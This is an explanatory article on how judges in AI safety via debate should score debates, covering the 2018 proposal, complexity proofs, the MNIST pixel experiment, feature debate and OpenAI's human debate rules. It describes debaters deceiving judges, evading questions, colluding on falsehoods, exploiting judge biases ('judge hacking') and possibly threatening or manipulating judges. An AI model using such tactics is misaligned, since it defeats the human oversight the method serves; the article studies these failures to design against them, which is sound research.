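# How should AI debates be judged? The rules proposed since 2018 and what is known about them

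## How an AI debate is run and what its judge decides

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot reliably check on their own. Two systems argue before a judge, who picks a winner, and both learn from that ruling as their reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. Researchers have disagreed ever since about what the judge should reward, which matters because the systems will learn to produce whatever wins.

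Developers train language models on human judgement. People, or models standing in for them, score a system's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. This works as long as the scorers can tell good outputs from bad ones. A person can show a system how to label a photograph, and can recognise a robot's good backflip without being able to do one, but some answers contain flaws that a person will not notice without help. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Human approval does not indicate correctness on such tasks, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as giving AI systems accurate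 feedback during training even though the human judges have limited skill and time.

Debate assumes that a second system, as capable as the first and rewarded for beating it, will find any flaw in the first system's answer and show it to the judge. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. A novice cannot evaluate a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, but can watch another copy of AlphaZero respond, follow the game to its end and count the score.

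### One debate, step by step

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. In the original version they choose their own answers, which may be the same; many later experiments assign each debater a side. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, in support of their own answer or against the other's. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins. That decision sets each debater's payoff, the number it receives as its training reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the debaters to make high-payoff behaviour more likely.

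Irving and colleagues illustrate the exchange with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could wrongly think the matter settled after any statement, so the debate runs until one side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

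The debate over Alaska and Bali follows only one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. The judge treats that line as evidence about the rest of the tree, assuming that if Alice had a better objection to Bali, she would have used it. How reliable this inference is depends on how good the debaters are. If both are weak, an objection may be missing just because neither thought of it.

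Debates differ in who judges them and what each debater does. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human rulings and letting it judge most debates. Some recent work uses a weaker language model as the judge from the start. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution without offering his own.

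### What the debaters learn from the verdict

The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss. Kenton and colleagues use a constant-sum version with the same incentives, in which Alice receives r, the share of the judge's votes that go to her, and Bob receives 1−r. If Alice gets six of eight votes, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The method depends on each debater having a reason to expose the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but saw that because nobody has a definition of honesty on which to base the reward, the two could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false.

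Usually one model plays both debaters, which is called self-play. This keeps the opponents roughly equal, which matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. It also keeps practice at the right difficulty, since Bob's task gets harder whenever Alice improves.

This process should end in an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing its own. Suppose, as an invented example, that the only strategies are honesty and lying, that two debaters with the same strategy each win half the time, and that an honest debater beats a liar in 80% of debates. If both are honest, a debater that switches to lying lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 20%, so mutual honesty is an equilibrium. Now suppose the same debaters have a worse judge, and the liar wins 60% of debates against an honest opponent. Switching to lying then raises a debater's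 chance of winning from 50% to 60%, so mutual honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

Training may not reach an honest equilibrium even if one exists. Early on, the honest debater may argue so clumsily that the judge cannot tell it from the liar. Each then wins half the time, so the payoffs provide no training signal, meaning no information about which behaviour to strengthen. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, abramdemski (2020) stated that the judge's strategy must force a truthful equilibrium and give useful feedback while the debaters are still far from it. A human must also be able to carry out the strategy, both when the debaters are bad and when they are good.

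Debaters that learn to be honest may not stay honest. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, so one of them can win by lying again. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any investigation into scalable oversight should centre on learning, whereas much of the earlier theory focused on which answers a debate could certify.

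### The parts of a judgement rule

A judgement rule is the whole scheme for scoring a debate. It has three parts: the question put to the judge, the formula that turns the verdict into payoffs, and the method for combining verdicts when there is more than one.

The judge can be asked to assess the answer, the argument or the debaters' conduct. Kenton and colleagues have their judge decide whether Alice's final answer is correct, whatever the quality of her reasoning. The original proposal suggested rewarding the most useful true statement instead.

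The payoff formula determines how much a win is worth and whether its margin counts. If only winning or losing counts, a debater that is behind has reason to gamble. Suppose a judge could score Alice anywhere from −1 to 1, with Bob receiving the opposite score. A careful reply would certainly give her −0.2, a narrow loss. A wild claim would give her −0.9 four times out of five and 0.1 the fifth time. If only winning matters, the wild claim is better, because it wins a fifth of the time and the careful reply never does. If the payoff is the score itself, the careful reply is far better, because the wild claim averages −0.7. Irving and colleagues raised graded scores for this reason, but noted that they require more information from the judge. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a scheme that uses the judge's confidence instead. A judge who is 75% confident in one debater's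 answer gives that debater a small positive reward and the opponent a small negative one.

The way judges' verdicts are combined can change who wins. Say two judges favour Bob, with confidence of 40 and 45 on a scale of 100, and a third favours Alice with 95. A majority vote gives the debate to Bob, but a vote weighted by confidence gives it to Alice, by 95 to 85. Averaging the votes, as Kenton and colleagues do with eight samples from one judge model, would give Alice a score of one third and Bob two thirds. Judges can also discuss the debate before deciding, and may or may not have to agree. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and found that they differ in accuracy.

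### Alice, Bob and the deleted files

An invented debate shows how much it matters what question the judge is asked. A company wants to know whether a program ever deletes a customer's files without asking. The judge cannot read code. The true answer is yes, because a clean-up routine removes old files with no warning.

Alice answers yes. "The clean-up routine runs every night," she says, "and removes old files without asking." She offers no evidence and has one detail wrong, since the routine runs once a week. Bob answers no. He quotes the line that sets the schedule, which proves Alice wrong about "every night". He then quotes the lines that ask the customer to confirm each of the three delete commands in the program's menus. Everything he says in support of his answer is true.

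A careful judge might notice that Bob, in correcting the schedule, has confirmed that the routine exists, and that he never said it asks before deleting. She puts the chance that Alice's answer is right at 65%. If the likelier answer wins, Alice wins. If the better argument wins, the judge has to prefer Bob, who supported his points and caught a mistake while Alice merely asserted hers. Bob also wins if the first exposed falsehood loses. (His answer is false too, but nobody has shown that yet.)

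Suppose Alice has one more turn and quotes the line where the routine deletes a file without requesting confirmation. She now has the better argument as well as the answer that is more likely to be right. Bob still wins under the rule against exposed falsehoods, because her slip was exposed first.

In the last version, Bob quotes nothing and misses Alice's mistake. "Absolutely not," he says. "Every serious program asks before it deletes, this one is no exception, and Alice is trying to frighten you." He sounds so sure of himself that the judge ends up 70% confident in his answer and thinks he argued better.

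| What decides the debate | Bob exposes the slip | Alice then quotes the decisive line | Bob relies on tone alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likelier answer wins | Alice | Alice | Bob |
| The better argument wins | Bob | Alice | Bob |
| The first exposed falsehood loses | Bob | Bob | Bob (no falsehood exposed, so the judge picks the likelier answer) |

Rewording the question does not help in the last column, because all three rules depend on what the judge believes and Bob has changed that belief directly. A designer therefore has to consider manipulation as well as true answers and good arguments. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) runs much the same contest as an experiment. One language model gives a neutral, factual account of the correct answer, another argues forcefully and emotionally for a known falsehood, and a judge model picks one and rates its own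 confidence.

A debater can manipulate the judge even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win in many ways and can choose among them to serve some other purpose. Alice could win the debate about deleted files using only true statements, but select and order them so that the judge also comes to distrust the company that wrote the program. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater's small biases in each round don't change the outcome of the debate, but the information they convey about an unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A rule based only on the answer cannot discourage this.

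The three aims also conflict in practice. If the verdict depends only on the final answer, finding a flaw in Alice's reasoning does not settle the debate, because her answer may still be right. Kenton and colleagues note that the judge may then have to work out the answer independently, which is much harder than confirming a single mistake and loses part of debate's intended benefit. They also limit the length of Bob's criticism so that he can't sway the judge with volume, but concede that the limit can stop him from explaining a subtle error properly.

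### Why the choice weighs more in training

A bad verdict in a single debate results in one wrong decision, but during training the verdict also changes how the debaters behave in the next debate, and this repeats over many debates.

Random mistakes by the judge do limited harm. If a behaviour deserves to win 60% of the time and the judge reverses one verdict in ten at random, it still wins 58%, so training still favours it, though less strongly. But if the judge makes a systematic mistake, such as giving a confident tone five extra wins in every hundred whether the answer is true or false, training strengthens that tone in right and wrong answers alike. Self-play does not automatically remove the habit, because the opponent is the same model and also benefits from it. The opponent has a reason to expose the trick only if the judge rewards doing so with wins.

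Carro and colleagues call this exploitation of a judge's biases judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues saw it in their early runs and think debate training will probably produce it by default unless the designers restrict the players. Asking the same judge eight times doesn't help much, because a blind spot will affect all eight votes. Panels of different judges are more promising, but Voudouris warns in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that they help when the judges' errors are relatively uncorrelated and can make matters worse when the judges share a bias.

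Debate may also be used only during training. Irving and colleagues say that, once trained, a system can simply state its answer without a debate. Anything the judge wrongly rewarded during training can then show up in answers that no opponent challenges.

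## The first rule: reward the most useful true statement (2018–2019)

The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues gives an example instruction for the judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The statement has to be both useful and true. In the holiday debate, "Alaska is a state" should not win because it doesn't help anyone, and neither should "Bali has no tourists in July" if it is false, however useful it would be. The judge often cannot check what the agents say, so in practice the winner is the agent whose statement the judge believes is the most useful true one after hearing the other side attack it.

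The proposal therefore rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others. Where it holds, they hope that at every equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

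Irving and colleagues add guidance for a few cases that their one-sentence instruction leaves open. The judge should punish a debater whose statement the other has shown to be misleading, even if the original question then goes unanswered. A debater may also win by saying that it doesn't know, if it can defend its ignorance. If it didn't have to defend it, "I don't know" would win every debate. For example, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. The balance between accepting and rejecting such answers is hard to monitor. Researchers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but might not notice a debater claiming knowledge it lacks if its opponent can't win by objecting.

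### Why a debater that switches arguments loses

If the judge could correctly compare any two holiday destinations, two statements would settle the question. Alice would have to open with the best destination, because otherwise Bob would name a better one and win. The debate over Alaska and Bali goes on for longer because real judges overlook things such as passports.

Suppose that after Bob proposes Bali, Alice says "Wait, no... Hawaii!" instead of raising the passport problem. Irving and colleagues hold that Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and Alice has not disputed it. This convention against switching applies even though Hawaii may well be the best of the three, and a judge who took the instruction literally might decide that naming it was the most useful true statement. If Alice could switch without penalty, she would have little reason to open with her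 best answer, and Bob would have to prepare a refutation of every destination she might move to.

Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk. They are concerned with the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments they have. Earlier in training, though, the same convention punishes a debater for noticing its own mistake.

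Under a related convention, Alice can win by refuting a single argument of Bob's, however many he made. In competitive debating, by contrast, a team loses credit for each opposing argument it leaves unanswered. The convention keeps debates short, but it can be hard for the judge to apply. If Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker, misleading point, and Alice exposes the weaker one, the judge may go on believing the other. The convention is also too harsh on a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, any of which might fail. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters in such cases state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

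### What the complexity proof shows

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A machine solves a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a machine can check in polynomial time. Whether a large sudoku has a solution is one such problem, since finding a solution may take very long but checking one is quick. Similarly, a judge with a single adviser, honest or dishonest, can use solutions the judge could not have found, but must be able to check them.

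PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and computer scientists believe it is much larger. A typical PSPACE problem is deciding which player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate of polynomial length, gives the right answer.

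The proof replaces the judge with a function H, which reads the question q and all the statements and outputs true or false. Alice wins if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = true,

which means that she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies with x₁, she has a further statement x₂, and so on until H rules for her. With only x₀ in the formula, it describes NP. If the number of turns may grow with the length of the question, it describes PSPACE.

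Irving and colleagues describe the method in general terms, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six. She must split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that count in the same way.

| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's claim |
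|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 |
| 9–12 | 1 | 2 |
| 9–10 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 |

After four halvings, Alice is claiming that 9 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 3. The judge has only had to add and check one number. If Alice had said six at the start, she could have given true figures for every half, and Bob would have had no false figure to challenge. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, a hundred halvings are enough, while testing every number separately would take more than 10³⁰ checks.

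The path from 1–16 down to 9 settles the whole count only because Bob challenged the ranges where Alice's figures were wrong. If he had challenged the range 1–8, where her figure of four was correct, she would have won with a false total. The theorem rules out this mistake by assuming "optimal play" between debaters with unlimited computing power.

The theorem also assumes a judge that never makes an error and is chosen to suit the problem. In the prime-counting debate, the judge follows a procedure designed for counting primes rather than deciding which debater said the most useful true thing. The proof therefore shows that a suitable way of judging exists for each problem, but not that the 2018 instruction is suitable. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They infer from it that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can do,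 and they leave open whether people are above that threshold.

A follow-up, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), describes debate as an amplifier that would extend a strong judge's reasoning and magnify a weak judge's biases. It presents the threshold between strong and weak judges as an intuition that could be wrong, for instance because the ability required may vary widely between questions.

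Randomness is a further difficulty. Debaters can check a long simulation by halving it, as they halve a range of numbers, but only if each step has a single correct outcome. If the steps involve chance, Alice can choose outcomes that are each plausible but extremely improbable together. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that the 2018 framework relies on an honest debater that can simulate deterministic systems for an exponential number of steps, a limitation that later proofs address.

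### Debating a handwritten digit

The experiment in the 2018 paper used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, four or six in total, and could choose only pixels that were part of the written digit.

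The judge was an image classifier, a neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. It gave each digit a score, and the debater whose digit scored higher won. The researchers kept the classifier fixed and did not train the debaters. A search program with full access to the judge played each side, trying 10,000 continuations before every move.

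In the main version, the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed. In the other version, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could change its lie during the game.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

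Debate helped the classifier in every condition, and most when the liar couldn't change its claim. That supports the convention against switching arguments. The comparison with random pixels favors committed debate, because its judge chose between two digits while the unaided classifier chose among ten. Irving and colleagues partly corrected for this by playing out all nine possible lies for each image and giving the liar the win if any succeeded.

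In OpenAI's blog post on the proposal, Irving and colleagues suggest that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than ones that convincingly support a lie. Suppose the digit is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals the curve at the bottom, which both digits share, and the honest debater replies with inked pixels at the top right, where most sixes have none. Successful liars mostly claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules may explain this, because the honest debater could not reveal black pixels, and the best proof that a digit is not an 8 would be a black pixel where an 8 has ink.

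The experiment did not test consultancy, in which a single adviser has no opponent, so it cannot separate the benefit of an opponent from that of having someone choose pixels deliberately. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a later version that adds consultancy, gives every method the same number of image cells to reveal, and trains the judge on the kind of selections it will face.

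A classifier can show that honest selection beats dishonest selection for one particular pattern of judging errors, but it tells us much less about human judges. People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias, whereas a classifier has no prior opinion on the question. The experiment also never tested "the most useful true thing" as a rule, because the classifier didn't have to interpret an instruction and the evidence was pixels, which can't be false the way sentences can. The liar only had to defend a wrong answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* notes that debate experiments have reduced lying to this, though a lie also requires a speaker who believes the claim is false.

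A few informal games with people filled part of this gap. In one, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. Honest players tended to win, but the organisers usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie quickly. An AI might not find this hard. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also reports a debate between two experts in theoretical computer science, in which a lay judge believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert didn't realise this. In a second debate, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout.

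### Debates in which every statement is true

Even if the judge rewards only true statements, a debater can mislead by choosing which truths to reveal, as in the pixel game. Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model of this problem, called feature debate, in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* In the model, the world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of those features, such as the probability that a machine works. Each debater states an answer, then reveals one feature per round for N rounds. Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters never lie about a feature, because an opponent could point out the lie and the judge could test it.

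The judge starts with a probability for every possible world and updates it correctly on each revealed feature. Let b be the judge's final estimate. Alice's payoff is then

|b − Bob's answer| − |b − Alice's answer|,

and Bob receives the negative of this. Whoever is closer to the judge's final belief wins, by a margin that depends on how much closer. (Like Irving and colleagues, Kovařík and Carey keep the game zero-sum to discourage collusion.) If all the relevant features come out, the judge's estimate is the truth. Since either debater can reveal N features without any help, optimal play yields the truth whenever the answer depends on at most N features.

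The guarantee no longer holds if there is one more relevant feature than that. One of Kovařík and Carey's examples is a statement that is true only if several conditions all hold. Suppose, for instance, that a machine works only if all four of its parts work. The judge gives each part a 50% chance of working, and so starts with a 1/16 chance that the machine works. In fact all four parts work, so the true answer is 1. Alice says 1 and Bob says 0, and each has two turns.

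Alice shows that one part works, which raises the judge's estimate to 1/8. Bob reveals the colour of the casing. Alice shows that a second part works, which raises the estimate to 1/4, and Bob reveals the weight. Alice's payoff is |1/4 − 0| − |1/4 − 1| = −1/2, so she loses even though her answer is correct. The best answer for either debater is 1/4, which is 3/4 away from the truth. With four turns each, Alice could show that all four parts work, the estimate would reach 1, and her payoff would be 1.

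Showing a broken part would have won Bob the debate immediately, so a judge who asked why he never showed one would have concluded that there was none. The judge in the 2018 proposal makes this kind of inference from what a strong debater leaves unsaid, but the judge in feature debate treats the evidence as if nobody had selected it. Some of the failure therefore comes from how the feature debate judge reasons, and a judge who considered the debaters' motives would avoid that part.

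On other questions, debate fails without favouring either side. For example, suppose a lamp is on if an odd number of four switches are up. If the judge considers up and down equally likely for each switch, the judge's estimate of the probability that the lamp is on stays at one half until the fourth switch is revealed. With three or fewer turns each, both debaters do best to answer 0.5, which is wrong by one half whether the lamp is on or off.

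Debaters can also stall. Bob raises a problem that seems fatal, and Alice has to use a turn to state the fact that solves it, just as expedited service answers the passport objection. In a worse version, each problem takes her several turns to explain away, and Bob can keep raising new ones until the judge loses patience.

The effect of speaking order sometimes reveals these failures. Kovařík and Carey show that when the order makes a large difference to the payoffs, the debate is probably far from the truth. The MNIST results fit this. With an uncommitted liar and four pixels, the honest debater won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. With a committed liar, the gap shrank from 17 points to 3, and accuracy was much higher. But a small gap doesn't show that a debate is accurate, since the machine debate has the same outcome whoever speaks first and that outcome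 is badly wrong.

### A biased or hurried judge, and payment by degree

Kovařík and Carey propose modelling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong probabilities but updates them correctly. They don't prove a general result about such judges, but the example of the machine with four working parts suggests what to expect. The table shows the final probability that judges with different starting beliefs about each part assign to the machine working.

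| Turns per debater | Each part works 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 25% | 81% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A judge's wrong starting belief does great damage in a short debate but none once Alice has shown every part. Showing more evidence therefore corrects a bias in the starting belief, but it will not help a judge who misreads each new piece.

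Bias can also make a debate unstable. In the lamp example, suppose the judge is 99% sure that any given switch is down, when all four are up. The judge starts with a 4% estimate that the lamp is on. As the judge learns the position of each switch, the estimate jumps to 97%, falls to 2%, jumps to 99% and ends at zero. The judge is confident at nearly every stage, yet stopping one switch early would give the wrong answer. This would almost never happen if the judge's 99% were accurate, because four switches would rarely all be up, but it could happen often if the judge is wrong about how switches usually stand.

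Some questions are easier to judge in a short debate. If the pieces of evidence are independent, each multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, and both debaters do best to present their strongest pieces. The result can still be wrong if one side has many weak arguments. Suppose the odds start even, Alice has two facts that each multiply the odds in her favour by four, and Bob has six that each halve them. After two turns each, the odds are 4 to 1 in Alice's favour, an estimate of 80%. With all eight facts, they are 1 to 4, or 20%. But if debaters present their strongest evidence first, a judge who knows roughly how many facts remain can work out how far the estimate might still move.

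Kovařík and Carey also consider a judge who learns each feature one binary digit at a time. They can guarantee an approximate answer if some features matter much more than others. Suppose the answer varies by at most L, and the first feature accounts for at most half of that, the second for at most a quarter, and so on. After N rounds, the error is at most L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down. For L = 1, that is 0.125 after nine rounds and about 0.03 after twenty-five. The machine does not meet this condition, because any of its four parts can change the answer completely.

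Their payoff already depends on how much closer one debater's answer is to the judge's estimate than the other's. They also mention an alternative that divides the reward in inverse proportion to each debater's distance from that estimate. In the machine debate with two turns each, the estimate ends at 0.25. If Alice answers 0.3 and Bob answers 0, a win-or-lose rule gives Alice the whole reward. The original formula gives her a payoff of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the alternative gives her five sixths of the reward. The formulas differ in how strongly they reward a small improvement, which could matter for training. But all three give the most to the answer closest to the judge's final estimate, so none would help a debater who gave the correct answer of 1.

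High-level claims would help, but feature debate excludes them. Kovařík and Carey regard such claims, and holding debaters to them, as critical to the success of debate. If Alice could say "all four parts work", and the judge required Bob to name one that doesn't, he would have no answer and she would win in a single exchange. The 2018 instruction does not require Bob to reply to her claim.

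## Rules learned from debates between people (2019–2020)

In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano, Irving and others at OpenAI staged debates between people and saw dishonest debaters get away with not replying. The team wanted rules that would let someone with no expertise get correct answers from human experts, and hoped to use similar rules to train AI systems.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates in which two people who understood a question argued before a judge who did not. One debater defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.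 The team had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed the answer but none of the debaters could explain it.

At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, in messages of up to 350 characters, and workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts. These workers tended to rush, but the debates were still unreliable when smart, motivated judges questioned the debaters and spent about an hour doing so. The team then aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes. It ran debates, looked for the trick that had misled the judges, changed the rules to stop it and tried again. This method finds faults quickly but does not measure how much each change helped.

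### How dishonest debaters won

The most common trick was evasion. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater claimed not to understand the question and asked another one instead. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Barnes explained in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast that reading more closely would not have been enough, because if two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson can't tell which alleged mistake to look into.

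Dishonest debaters also succeeded by controlling the framing. They would break a problem down in the wrong way, then make true claims that led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking this argument than when the debate focused on their own explanation.

The team changed the rules repeatedly during 2019 and 2020. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) lists most of the problems and the changes the team made in response.

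| How a dishonest debater could win | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions | Debaters make separate claims, and the debate moves to one disputed claim |
| Choosing the frame and leaving the opponent to attack it | Both debaters explain and both attack |
| Making true claims that mislead together | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Using a word in two senses | Debaters can question an earlier copy of their opponent |
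| Arguing over what counts as "true" | The judge decides which answer is better |
| Raising the same question endlessly | A debater pays to choose what to dispute next |
| Overstating certainty | The payoff depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

### The rules, step by step

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the 2019 rules with a dispute about prime numbers. Bob, the dishonest debater, claims there are nine primes up to 20, and Alice, the honest one, objects that there are eight.

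1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of two to four short claims. The argument and the statement it supports must fit into 250 characters. Alice has to explain why there are eight primes as well as attack Bob's nine.
2. Each debater then objects to parts of the other's argument, or to the way its parts fit together. Alice objects to Bob's claim that there are five primes up to 10, because there are only four.
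3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it was aimed at.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new, shorter debate. Whoever wins this debate wins the whole game, so Bob can no longer fall back on other points.
5. The process repeats until no challenged objection remains or the debate reaches its depth limit, the maximum number of further rounds. The judge then decides the last dispute, reading earlier rounds only for context.

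This process, called recursion, gives the judge a small question instead of a large one. In the example, the final dispute is over whether there are one or two primes between 5 and 10, so the judge doesn't have to decide who argued better overall.

If the judge chose which dispute to pursue, the choice would be a guess. In 2019 the team let the dishonest debater choose, to make the test as hard as possible. The later rules let either debater choose by giving up a small part of its score. Suppose a win is worth 100 points and each choice takes away 2. If Alice needs five choices to reach Bob's mistake, she gives up 10 points and wins 100. Bob can give up points to explore her argument too, but if it is sound, he will never find a mistake that earns them back. If both want to choose, one is picked at random, and if neither does, the debate ends. Without the deduction, Bob could keep returning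 to the same question and force a draw, which Barnes considers as harmful as a dishonest win.

The judge also needs to know what an unchallenged claim means. Under the 2019 rules, judges assumed that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so they could accept anything both debaters agreed on. If a debater conceded an objection, they assumed that it would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this second assumption was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection with a better chance than that, even one that will probably fail. The honest debater should challenge it only if doing so gives a better chance of winning than conceding it. What the judge should infer therefore depends on how the debaters behave, which in turn depends on what the judge infers. (Christiano soon proposed an instruction that varies with the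 number of rounds remaining.)

Assuming that one debater is honest causes problems in training, where both may be dishonest. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, the assumption does not harm the equilibrium. But a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a liar no reason to lie slightly less. One reader replied that the more blatant liar will usually get caught first, which would reward lying less. This works only if judges also punish lies about irrelevant points.

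### The better answer instead of the true one

In the 2019 rules, the judge decided whether adding the objection made a claim more accurate and helpful. By late 2020, debaters gave competing answers to questions, and the judge chose the better answer. Barnes and Christiano made this change because even a plain statement can be hard to call true or false. Their example is "The King of France is bald", since France has no king.

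An answer can also be true but unhelpful. Filan was born in Australia but lives in the United States, so the true answer "yes" would mislead someone who asks whether he is Australian in order to find out where he lives. A judge comparing answers can prefer one that says where he lives. The judge can also prefer "probably" to a confident answer that goes beyond the evidence.

The disadvantage is that "better" brings in the judge's own values. Barnes told Filan that some student debaters argue that the judge has a moral duty to vote for them, whatever the facts. An AI debater could likewise argue that a ruling in its favour would have good consequences, or it could threaten the judge. Barnes did not want to exclude moral arguments altogether, because people will also want to ask AI systems what they should do.

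Debates in which the answers are probabilities need a different scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. Alice says 98% and Bob says 99.99%. If the debater closer to the outcome wins, Bob wins 98 times out of 100, even though Alice is right about the probability. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the highest score on average by reporting what they really believe. Under the logarithmic version, Bob scores 0.02 points more than Alice when the claim is true and 5.3 points less when it is false, so his exaggeration leaves him about 0.09 points behind her on average.

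### Cross-examination

Recursion made ambiguity a bigger problem because it takes claims out of context. Bob argues that there are five primes up to 10 because there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The first count is correct (2, 3 and 5). The second is correct if "between" includes 5, but then Bob has counted 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, he counts nothing twice, but the second count is wrong because only 7 is left. Bob would like to use the first meaning if Alice disputes the second count, and the second meaning if she disputes adding the two counts.

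Under the cross-examination rule, Alice can question a copy of Bob saved just after he made the claim. She asks the copy what "between" means. It doesn't know which part she will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. She attacks the count if it says 5 is excluded, and the sum if it says 5 is included. If the copy picks a meaning at random, she can ask several times and show the judge two conflicting answers. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge reads only what she quotes.

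A judge could sort out the ambiguity in "between" without help, but the same trick was harder to expose in the physics debates. In one, a debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the tub overflows only if the ice and air together displace more, and they don't. Explaining this within 250 characters worked only sometimes. In cross-examination, the honest debater can ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If it doesn't, the overflow doesn't follow, and if it does, the claim that "the iceberg" sinks lower is wrong, because the air escapes instead of sinking.

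Barnes first considered having debaters write down every claim they might need, but the debate could take far too many possible turns. Questioning a saved copy commits them without requiring them to write everything down. It works best if Alice can predict the copy's answers and choose her attack accordingly. Barnes expects she can, because both debaters would be copies of one model and would share its internal computations.

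### Why cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP

A debate under the 2018 rules can't go beyond PSPACE, because a machine can work out who wins by trying every line of play in turn, using only about as much memory as the transcript takes up. The transcript can't be longer than the judge can read. With cross-examination, debate can reach NEXP. This class is like NP, but its proofs can be exponentially long and checking them may take exponential time, meaning the number of steps may grow as fast as 2 raised to a power of the question's length. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and computer scientists believe it is larger.

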